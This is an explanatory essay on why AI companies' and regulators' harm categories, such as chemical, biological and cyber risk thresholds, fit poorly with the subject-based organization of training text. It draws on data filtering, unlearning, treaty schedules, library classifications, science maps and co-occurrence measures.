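# How harm categories in AI policy fit the way knowledge is organized in training text

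## What is a harm category, and what is a training corpus?

A librarian sorts research papers by subject, so a paper on how a team made a vaccine goes under immunology, the study of how the body defends itself against disease. Someone who works on AI policy might sort by what people could do with the information, and reasonably file the same paper under biological risk. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the knowledge used to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to develop biological weapons.

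Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people have mostly grouped by subject, as a librarian would. Governments and AI companies write rules about what those models must not help with, and these rules group material by the harm it could help cause. A *harm category* is a class of harm that such rules single out, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several of the best-known categories concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A *corpus* is the body of text or other data on which developers train a model.

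### How a model learns from a corpus

Developers train a language model in stages, and it picks up much of its factual knowledge in the first and largest, pretraining. The model's only task in this stage is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the steps in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program checks which token came next, measures how far off the model was, and adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the model would do slightly better on that stretch. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is always the next token in the text.

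The measure of error is called *loss*. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −log(probability of the correct next token)

With natural logarithms, a model's loss on a token is about 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave the right token a probability of 0.01. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. A high average loss on virology papers means that the model predicts them badly, which researchers take as a sign that it has learned little virology.

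A model that learns to predict words also picks up knowledge of the subjects they describe. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model that must complete "The square root of 4 is" will do better if it has picked up some arithmetic, and one that must say who wrote *A Room of One's Own* will do better if it has picked up some literary history. Similarly, a model that trains on the vaccine paper and thousands of others like it picks up some immunology. One open training corpus they describe, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens of web text, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedia articles and social media posts. A paper in such a collection usually has a title and a recognizable subject, but no label for the harms it might serve.

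Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested how closely a model's knowledge follows its corpus. They studied OLMo-7B, whose corpus (a version of Dolma) is open to search. They asked the model about 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in twelve languages. For each fact, they also counted the documents that contain both of its terms. Such counts are used to measure *co-occurrence*, the appearance of terms or topics together in the same documents more often than chance would predict. Late in training, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a right answer was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For English, a crude rule that the model knows a fact if its two terms share at least 108 documents was right 82 percent of the time.

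*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) had already found the same correlation with frequency in older models. The correlation might only mean that common facts are easier, but researchers have also run experiments that change the corpus. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that performance on a fact falls when researchers remove the relevant documents before training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, describes the reverse experiment. The model's developers found web pages that helped to answer test questions, added them to the training data, and saw factual scores rise.

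The contents of the corpus strongly affect what a model knows, but that knowledge does not correspond to individual documents one by one. In Catalan, the frequency rule that Liu and colleagues used was right only 63 percent of the time. The model knew many facts that were rare in Catalan text, probably because it had learned them in English. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses CommonCanvas, an image-generation model trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because people took holiday photographs at Disney World and licensed those. Even if developers remove every document that states a fact outright, a model may still piece it together from the rest.

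### Knowledge, capability and harm

People who write about AI risk often fail to distinguish between what a model knows, what it can do and what damage results. Knowledge means facts, such as which cells produce antibodies. Roland and colleagues define a *capability* roughly as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing is an example. Harm is an outcome in the world, and it also requires a person, an intention and materials.

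Developers distinguish between knowing and doing when they interpret their own tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. Despite the word "capabilities" in the test's name, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is therefore careful to treat a new model's score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish.

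Other work is looser. Roland and colleagues define a capability by tasks but measure it by loss on text from a given field. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, lists as a limitation that the evaluations measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. When such a study reports that it removed a virology capability, this strictly means that the model now predicts virology papers badly. The model will probably be bad at virology tasks too, but that is an inference.

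The step from capability to harm is longer because it depends on a person. Bogen and colleagues point out that whether a user can make a toxic molecule, for example, depends partly on what they already know. A user might have instructions from elsewhere and need only an explanation of a point they don't understand, or they might lack only a single fact about one chemical reaction, innocuous by itself. The same explanation, given to a chemistry student, is ordinary teaching. Even a well-informed person then has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much protection those obstacles still provide.

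*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task using only web search, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also have an AI model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) compared how leading organizations use the word and found that their definitions contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the word for what bad actors could do. Anthropic uses it similarly, with a focus on CBRN risks, but does not define a method. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human in the comparison. In the RAND sense, a model that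 helps a student pass an immunology exam provides uplift, even though no harm is involved.

*Dual-use knowledge* is knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the examples of cybersecurity, which can help people repair or exploit weaknesses in software, and virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious person design a pathogen. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, adds the condition that a dual-use concept is not harmful in itself but becomes beneficial or harmful depending on the context. By that definition, the vaccine paper is dual-use even if nobody ever misuses it, and so is a great deal of other knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that a person could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and that removing all of it from a model to prevent this would probably go too far.

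### Taking knowledge out

Developers who want a model to lack some piece of knowledge can act before or after training. *Data filtering* means removing chosen material from a corpus before training a model on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed training documents that automatic classifiers had flagged, then studied whether the resulting model durably lacked the knowledge in question. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Bogen and colleagues also count retraining from scratch without the unwanted data as unlearning, but under the definitions here it is data filtering. They warn that many methods called unlearning only suppress outputs, so the model stops giving the answer but the information may still be in its parameters.

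Either way, somebody has to list the material that the model should not know (the *forget set*) and the material that it should still know (the *retain set*). Roland and colleagues worked with four specialized fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer who wanted a model for a vaccine laboratory might put virology in the retain set and the others in the forget set, then hope for low loss on virology and general text and high loss on the other three fields.

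Lisp was included as a *proxy*, harmless or less harmful material that stands in for dangerous material in an experiment. Lisp is rare compared with mainstream programming languages, so it could represent specialized code that a company might want to restrict. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* likewise targeted what the paper calls biothreat proxy knowledge. Proxies allow researchers to do the work safely and publish it, but a result on a proxy applies to the dangerous material only to the extent that the two are similar.

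Researchers judge a filter by its *precision* and *recall*. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and an expert decides that 20 of them belong in the forget set. A filter flags 50 documents, including 16 of the expert's 20. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are true targets, here 16 out of 50, or 32 percent. Recall is the share of true targets that the filter flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Deleting everything the filter flagged would remove 34 documents that should have been kept and miss 4 of the targets. A looser filter might catch those 4, but it would usually remove more harmless text as well.

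Both figures depend on the expert's list. A second expert might take a wider view of the harm and count 40 targets, including all of the first expert's 20. If the filter had flagged 30 of those 40, its precision would be 60 percent and its recall 75 percent. The filter and the 50 documents it flagged would be the same, but the figures would differ because the experts disagree about papers like the one on the vaccine.

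### From outcomes to subjects

Reading a vaccine paper more closely may not show whether it belongs in a harm category, because policy writers define these categories by outcome and intention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold, which depends on whether a model gives a non-expert enough uplift to produce and deploy a weapon. A document has a subject but no intention, and its effects depend on who reads it. Somebody therefore has to translate a rule about outcome and intention into one about subject matter before it can be used to sort documents.

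Bogen and colleagues doubt that there is any obvious or appropriate way to do this for open-ended aims. In one of their examples, a developer wants an image model that cannot draw Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman is too narrow, because photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colors red and blue might work, but it would ruin the model for many other uses. The right boundary is somewhere in between, and the developer can't work it out from the word "Spiderman" alone.

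The labeling instructions in *ConceptGuard* turn requests into subject headings by asking for a short, standard label for the dual-use concept behind each one. In their example, a request to explain how to get past a firewall, which screens traffic into a computer system, is labeled "computer networks". That is a correct subject heading, but a forget set based on it would include much of the material in an ordinary computer science degree.

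Bogen and colleagues argue that topics such as synthetic biology are too broad and too vaguely specified for developers to single out and remove, though they say some proponents of unlearning assume this is possible. Anthropic, which has a stake in such methods, leaves the question open but concedes that certain dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any technique to separate the two. The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can test. They can pick a harm category, translate it into a set of documents, remove those documents, and measure how much of the target the model still knows and what else it has lost.

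## How do policymakers and AI companies define harm categories?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds (an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, for example) to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold is defined by an actor, a level of uplift and a consequence rather than by a subject area.

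The table compares this policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission presents the code as a way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

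| Threshold or risk | Actor | Uplift | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" | Potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Model replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | More frequent attacks with known agents |
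| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model with equipment | Makes a highly dangerous new threat possible, or does all the work | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google: CBRN | "low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| European Commission: CBRN | "malicious actors"; unspecified for accidents | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | CBRN attacks or accidents |
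| OpenAI: cyber, High | Unspecified | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | More attacks, on a larger scale |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Unspecified | Does the same against many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Catastrophe, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Google: cyber | Unspecified | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
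| European Commission: cyber | "malicious actors" | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems |

OpenAI's wording may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. On September 1, OpenAI was still judging its models by the 2025 thresholds.

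### What the wording leaves open

The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google uses a baseline without generative AI.

All three baselines include libraries and search engines. Under OpenAI's baseline, the hypothetical novice already has access to any virology paper that was on the open web in 2021. On a strict reading, the paper itself therefore cannot be uplift. Uplift is whatever the model adds by finding the paper, explaining it and adapting it to the novice's problem. (A paper from 2025 is outside OpenAI's baseline, but only because of its date.) This definition makes sense for judging a model, but it is awkward for deciding which papers the model should train on.

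The degree of uplift is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the High threshold for biology and chemistry might mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, that is either 100 people or all million. It also calls the High threshold for cyberattack "pretty vague" and raises the concern that models could greatly help human attackers well before automating anything.

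The scale of harm can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code and a California law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both documents cover biological weapons, so a reader who knew only that a paper was "relevant to biological risk" wouldn't know which scale of harm applied.

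The second document also gives examples of what a model can do at each of three tiers of CBRN risk. In the lowest tier, the model finds relevant scientific literature, gives step-by-step guidance and troubleshoots common problems. In the middle tier, its help resembles a conversation with an expert, and the troubleshooting works. The two tiers could easily involve the same field and the same papers. They differ in how good the help is and for whom, so a label for the field would not distinguish them.

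### Nuclear and cyber risk

The four documents group weapons differently. Google and the European Commission put all CBRN weapons in one category. Anthropic had thresholds for CBRN weapons in 2025, but its current policy has them only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracked CBRN threats as one category in 2023 but later split them. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk among areas that need more research before the company can track them fully.

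OpenAI attributes its different treatment of nuclear risk to limited access to information. In its later governance document, the company says that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The different treatment therefore reflects what OpenAI's own staff can assess. Nuclear physics is still in the training corpus, in textbooks and on the open web, whichever list the company puts the risk on.

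OpenAI's framework keeps chemistry and biology in one category, but the company prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, arguing that biological threats are potentially more severe. That may be a reasonable way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, since the safeguards cover both kinds of weapon. But a librarian would shelve virology and chemistry separately, and a model could in principle be strong in one and weak in the other.

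Definitions of cyberattack risk often don't specify the human actor. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds describe what the model can automate without specifying who is using it. When OpenAI restated the High threshold in its governance document, it kept most of the wording but added that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". Anthropic's policy, which covers only the catastrophic risks that the company gives the highest priority, has no separate threshold for cyberattack. The company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and other work.

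A reader who has only a document would struggle to decide whether it belongs in any of these categories, because the definitions depend on the actor, the uplift and the consequence, which are all outside the text. Governments faced a similar difficulty long before language models, when they had to regulate chemicals, pathogens and experiments that also have peaceful uses. They have defined what they regulate by listing specific items, by activity and by purpose.

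### By list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Countries must declare certain activities with scheduled chemicals and accept inspections, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1. The United States keeps a comparable list of *select agents*, more than 60 pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. To work with one, a laboratory must register with the government, and its staff must pass security checks.

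A reader can usually apply a list by searching the document for the listed names and their synonyms, and a computer can do this almost as well. Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals, so a chemist may have to help, but the chemist doesn't need to guess anyone's intentions.

A harm category defined by a list can omit dangerous items. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not include chlorine, because waterworks and factories use it widely. Investigators for the treaty's enforcement body nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used it as a weapon. The nerve agent in the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, belonged to a family that the schedules did not then cover. Member states agreed to add such agents in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020.

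The select agent list has similar gaps. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its benchmark for a catastrophe, but the natural virus that causes it was not put on the list, although certain laboratory-made hybrids were added in 2021. Leaving off the natural virus was reasonable because the list restricts possession, and restricting a virus that had already infected much of the world would have hampered research while doing little to keep anyone from obtaining it.

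Using these lists on text creates a further problem, because they were meant for materials stored in freezers and tanks. A document that names a listed pathogen might be a treatment guideline, a history of a past epidemic or advice to farmers, and a search for the name would flag all of them. It would also flag our vaccine paper if the vaccine were against a listed disease, but would not flag the same methods if the researchers had worked on an unlisted one.

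### By activity

Since 2012 the US government has had special rules for *dual-use research of concern*, life-science research whose results people could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Under the original policy, a project needed further review if it involved at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of experiment, such as those that would make an agent spread more easily or make a vaccine less effective. In that review, experts judged whether somebody could misuse the results.

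A new policy in May 2024 widened the scope to many more agents and nine kinds of experimental outcome. It put research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen in a separate category with stricter oversight. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes and by whether the work could have "significant societal consequences", without limiting it to a list of agents.

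In thirteen years the rules went from a short list of agents to a long one and then, in the order's definition, to no list. Each change covers research that the previous version would have missed, but also makes the rule harder to apply. Someone checking a list can stop once they see that an agent isn't on it, while applying the phrase "significant societal consequences" requires a forecast about any infectious agent.

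Our reader could apply part of a rule of this kind to a document. A trained virologist can tell from a paper's methods and results whether the researchers changed how a pathogen spreads. In one respect this is easier than reviewing proposals, because officials who do that have to guess how an experiment will turn out. But the last step, judging whether the results could be misused and how badly, still depends on facts outside the paper.

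Much of a training corpus also doesn't describe experiments. A textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells, or a forum post about a failed laboratory procedure, doesn't report research of concern in the policy's sense. A person might still learn something from either that they could use for good or harm. Rules about activities were a way to oversee laboratories, and they don't cover most written knowledge.

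### By purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, not by the schedules. Its definition covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes a similar approach and has no list of agents.

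A purpose test matches harm much more closely than a list does. Chlorine is on no schedule, but the test counts it as a weapon if an army intends to drop it on a town, and not if a waterworks uses it. The test also covers a new poison from the day somebody makes it for use as a weapon, so the drafters didn't have to predict what chemists would invent.

The purpose is hard to determine. For chemicals, inspectors have some physical evidence. They can ask why a pesticide factory holds far more of an ingredient than its output could need, or why it has equipment that makes no commercial sense. The phrase about types and quantities is there partly to give people something they can check, since they can't observe intent directly.

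Our reader has no such evidence, because a text has no quantity that would reveal its purpose. Occasionally a writer does state a harmful purpose, as in a manual for terrorists, and then the test works. But the vaccine paper's stated purpose is to prevent disease, and that stays the same whoever reads it. Nearly all of the scientific literature passes if the reader judges by the author's purpose, and the reader can only guess at the purposes of possible future readers.

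The Convention deals with this by basing its ban on purpose and its routine inspections on the schedules. Inspectors don't have to prove intent before visiting a plant that makes a scheduled chemical, and a government can't escape the ban by choosing an unscheduled one. AI companies' definitions resemble the ban. Anyone filtering a corpus needs something closer to the schedules, and the thresholds in the table don't provide it.

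### Why companies and governments write categories this way

The AI companies wrote their thresholds to establish when they must act and who decides what to do. OpenAI describes its two levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". Under its 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

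The other documents work similarly. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic commits, regardless of what competitors do, to protections at its chemical and biological thresholds that include classifiers that screen conversations, access controls, and security measures. Google recommends a security level for each of its main thresholds and requires a written safety case before it releases a model that has reached one. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the EU code requires developers to always assess the risks of CBRN, cyber, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. If the level of risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess the model again.

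In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own definition of the Critical level for cyberattack. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

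"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for this job. The company judges one model at a time, with experts and a battery of tests, and a false alarm causes some delay and extra security. A data filter has to judge millions or billions of documents, mostly without human review. If it removed every document that nobody could rule out as a contribution to a biological weapon, it would remove a great deal of biology text.

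The companies also choose their categories with little reference to subjects. Google starts with a harm, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to it, and then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. OpenAI tracks a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These are good reasons for a company to track a risk, but they apply to outcomes, so a topic such as cell biology or computer networking can't pass or fail them.

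Leaving the wording loose has some benefit. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it has already revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once in 2026 to fit the threat better. A fixed list of topics would be easier to apply but would go out of date faster. However, loose wording means that two careful people can read the same threshold and disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and they would probably disagree more often about individual papers.

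A recital in the EU code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. The code leaves developers to decide where useful knowledge ends and dangerous knowledge begins. Some researchers have proposed rules designed for data, such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would grade biological data by the risk it poses. The frameworks in the table contain no equivalent for papers, textbooks and web pages.

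## How is knowledge grouped in textbooks, papers and web text?

Long before anyone wanted to filter training text, librarians and indexers had sorted many of the books and papers it now includes. They did this to help readers find things, and readers mostly search by subject.

### Subject headings and library classes

In biology and medicine, the main scheme is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the US National Library of Medicine uses to index PubMed, its database of biomedical papers. MeSH has about 30,000 headings, according to Dublin Core's *Medical Subject Headings* page. The library's *MeSH Tree Structures* divides them into 16 branches, such as anatomy, organisms, diseases, and drugs and chemicals. Each branch has up to thirteen levels, from general to specific, and a heading can appear in several places. The library has cautioned that the trees are meant to help people assign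 headings or search for papers, and are not an authoritative classification of knowledge.

Headings record what a paper is about, so an indexer might give our vaccine paper headings for the virus, the vaccine, antibodies and mice. MeSH has a heading for bioterrorism, but an indexer would use it for a paper on how hospitals should prepare for an attack, not for a vaccine paper that never mentions one. Most papers that somebody could misuse are about other subjects, so their headings don't mention misuse.

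General libraries often use the Dewey Decimal Classification, which gives each subject a number. The first digit is the main class (5 is science, for example), and later digits narrow the subject. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens of web text labeled with a Dewey-compatible scheme, so a web page about viruses gets much the same number as a library book about them.

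The boundaries in such a scheme are partly a matter of convenience. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which prepared scientific text for training, found Dewey's classes too fine for its purposes and in places out of date, so it merged and rearranged them. Dewey puts military science among the social sciences, but the paper moved it to engineering, next to agriculture and manufacturing. Both placements are defensible, and neither would bring together the chemistry, physics and biology that matter for weapons.

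Researchers who post papers on arXiv, a server for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, choose a main category and can add others. The category for cryptography and security includes papers on both attack and defense. Some experiments on removing knowledge from models use categories like these as ready-made labels.

### Maps of science

A program, rather than a librarian, groups the papers in a map of science. It measures how closely papers are related, using citations or shared words, and puts closely related ones into the same cluster. Researchers were already making maps from words in 1983, according to *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* (2022). CSET's *Map of Science* (2021), a large map made from citations, covers hundreds of millions of publications. It now has more than 91,000 clusters, by the count of the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project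 that maintains it. Papers in a cluster cite one another a lot, typically because they share a subject, but sometimes because they share a language.

Nobody tells the program which subjects to look for, so its clusters might not match the subject categories librarians use. In *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of topic the clusters match. They used 2.9 million PubMed papers from 2013 to 2017, which already had MeSH headings, and maps of the same papers made from citations and from words. For each heading, they picked the fewest clusters that together held a given share of its papers, such as half. They then calculated *purity*, the fraction of all the papers in those clusters that had the heading.

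Suppose 1,000 papers concern some topic, and the three clusters richest in them hold 500 of those papers along with 1,500 others. Purity is then 500 out of 2,000, or 25 percent. In filtering terms, Bascur and colleagues fixed the recall and measured the precision.

Bascur and colleagues repeated the comparison with 45 combinations of settings. Diseases had the highest purity in all 45 on the citation maps and in 43 on the word maps. Organisms and anatomy also had high purity. The branch that contains scientific disciplines was among the worst four on both kinds of map. They conclude that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields.

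Invasion biology is the study of species that spread outside their native range. When researchers looked for this field on a citation map, they found its papers scattered among clusters about particular species. A paper on an invasive crab, for example, would be grouped with other crab papers. I expect papers on a harm category to scatter in the same way, because they share a concern about consequences rather than an organism or a disease.

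A citation map usually puts each paper in a single cluster, even if the paper has several topics. Our vaccine paper could be grouped with other work on the same virus or on the same type of vaccine, but not both. Word maps can also group unrelated papers together, because a word like "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program. Bascur and colleagues cite earlier work in which citation maps were better at separating topics whose words have more than one meaning.

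### Papers as mixtures

A *topic model* lets a paper belong to several subjects at once. It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics:

p(word in document) = sum over topics of p(topic in document) × p(word in topic)

Suppose the vaccine paper is 60 percent immunology and 40 percent statistics. If "antibody" makes up 2 percent of the words in the immunology topic and none in the statistics topic, it should make up 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 percent, of the words in the paper. The program starts with only the word counts and searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for them. People choose the number of topics beforehand and name them afterward.

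This is a more realistic picture of a paper, but the topics still come from vocabulary. A harm category could appear as a topic only if its documents used distinctive words. A manual written for terrorists might use such words, but the vaccine paper uses the same words as other immunology papers.

### Sorting the web

Most training text now comes from the web, where few pages have a subject heading. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats for web pages. A topic is a page's subject matter, and a format is its style and setting, such as a tutorial, a question-and-answer forum or academic writing. The researchers had a large language model label examples, trained small classifiers to reproduce those labels, and ran the classifiers on a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

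The topics are very broad. Mathematics is part of "Science & Technology", and mining shares a topic with agriculture. The purpose was to improve models by adjusting the mix of training text, and broad groups were enough for that. Choosing better proportions of topics and formats raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6 percent.

Topic and format were nearly independent. They scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that one label carries no information about the other and 1 means that they are redundant. When Wettig and colleagues had a program form 24 clusters automatically, the clusters matched topic (0.46) more closely than format (0.13).

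A text's format may matter more for harm than for clustering. A tutorial and a research article on the same technique share a subject, but a novice would probably get more help from the tutorial. But nearly all tutorials are harmless, so adding a format label to a subject label would still not identify a harm category.

### Measuring co-occurrence

To see which topics and formats go together, Wettig and colleagues used a version of *pointwise mutual information*, a standard measure of co-occurrence. For two terms x and y it is

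log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where p(x) is the share of documents that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. If the terms were independent, p(x,y) would equal p(x)p(y), and the measure would be zero. It is positive when the terms appear together more often than chance would predict and negative when they do so less often.

In an invented collection of 1,000 documents, 50 contain the word "virus", 40 contain "vaccine" and 30 contain both. By chance, only 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2 documents would be expected to contain both. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 0.03 / 0.002 = 15, and its natural logarithm is 2.71. The table compares this pair with two others.

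| Pair | Documents with each term | Both, by chance | Both, in fact | Pointwise mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| virus, vaccine | 50, 40 | 2 | 30 | 2.71 |
| virus, average | 50, 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| virus, football | 50, 100 | 5 | 1 | −1.61 |

The measure is the same whichever term comes first, so it doesn't reflect the priorities of a policy reader who is interested in viruses but not vaccines. Those priorities also don't change how many documents the two words share. If the reader deletes all 50 documents that contain "virus", 30 of the 40 vaccine documents go too. If the reader keeps every document that mentions a vaccine, 30 of the 50 virus documents stay.

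High values can also come from very little evidence. Two rare names that appear only once, in the same document, would score 6.91, far above "virus" and "vaccine". Wettig and colleagues use a normalized version, which divides by log(1/p(x,y)) so that 1 means complete co-occurrence. "Virus" and "vaccine" then score 0.77, but the two rare names score 1. Anyone who uses the measure to draw up a forget set should also look at the counts.

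### Why textbooks and papers differ

Textbook writers save space by teaching a method once. A microbiology textbook might have a single chapter on growing cells in the laboratory, which brewers, hospital technicians and vaccine makers all need. A weapons program would need the same chapter, so removing it because of that use would also remove it for everyone else.

Research papers are organized in roughly the opposite way. Researchers assume readers know the standard methods, report one result, and publish it in a journal for their own field. Influenza appears in papers on virology, veterinary medicine, epidemiology, economics and history. To keep a model from learning anything about influenza, someone would have to search all these fields, and many of the papers they found would be mainly about something else.

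Individual papers also combine risky and safe work that uses the same methods. CSET identified about 7,000 PubMed papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, in which scientists altered pathogens to add or remove functions. Policymakers worry mainly about added functions, but CSET found that researchers use the same experimental procedures for both and often do both in one study. About 24 percent of the papers were related to vaccine development. "Virus" and "vaccine" in the invented collection are therefore a fair, if simplified, picture of the real literature.

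### Learning from fragments

Headings, clusters and web labels all apply to whole documents, but a model learns from each token, so a few sentences can teach it something unrelated to the rest of the document.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that they removed non-English web pages from the corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the corpus's 40 gigabytes of text. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French phrase and translated it, such as a remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum".

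GPT-2 nevertheless learned enough French from these fragments to translate a little. With some example translations in its prompt, it scored 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. That beat several earlier systems trained without translated examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score into English to the model's strong command of that language.

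In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked more directly for the passages behind a model's answers. An *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if its developers added a particular passage to the training data. The researchers applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and broke the estimates down by token. Sometimes most of a passage's influence came from one phrase or sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this result and GPT-2's French as evidence that models can learn from short stretches within documents.

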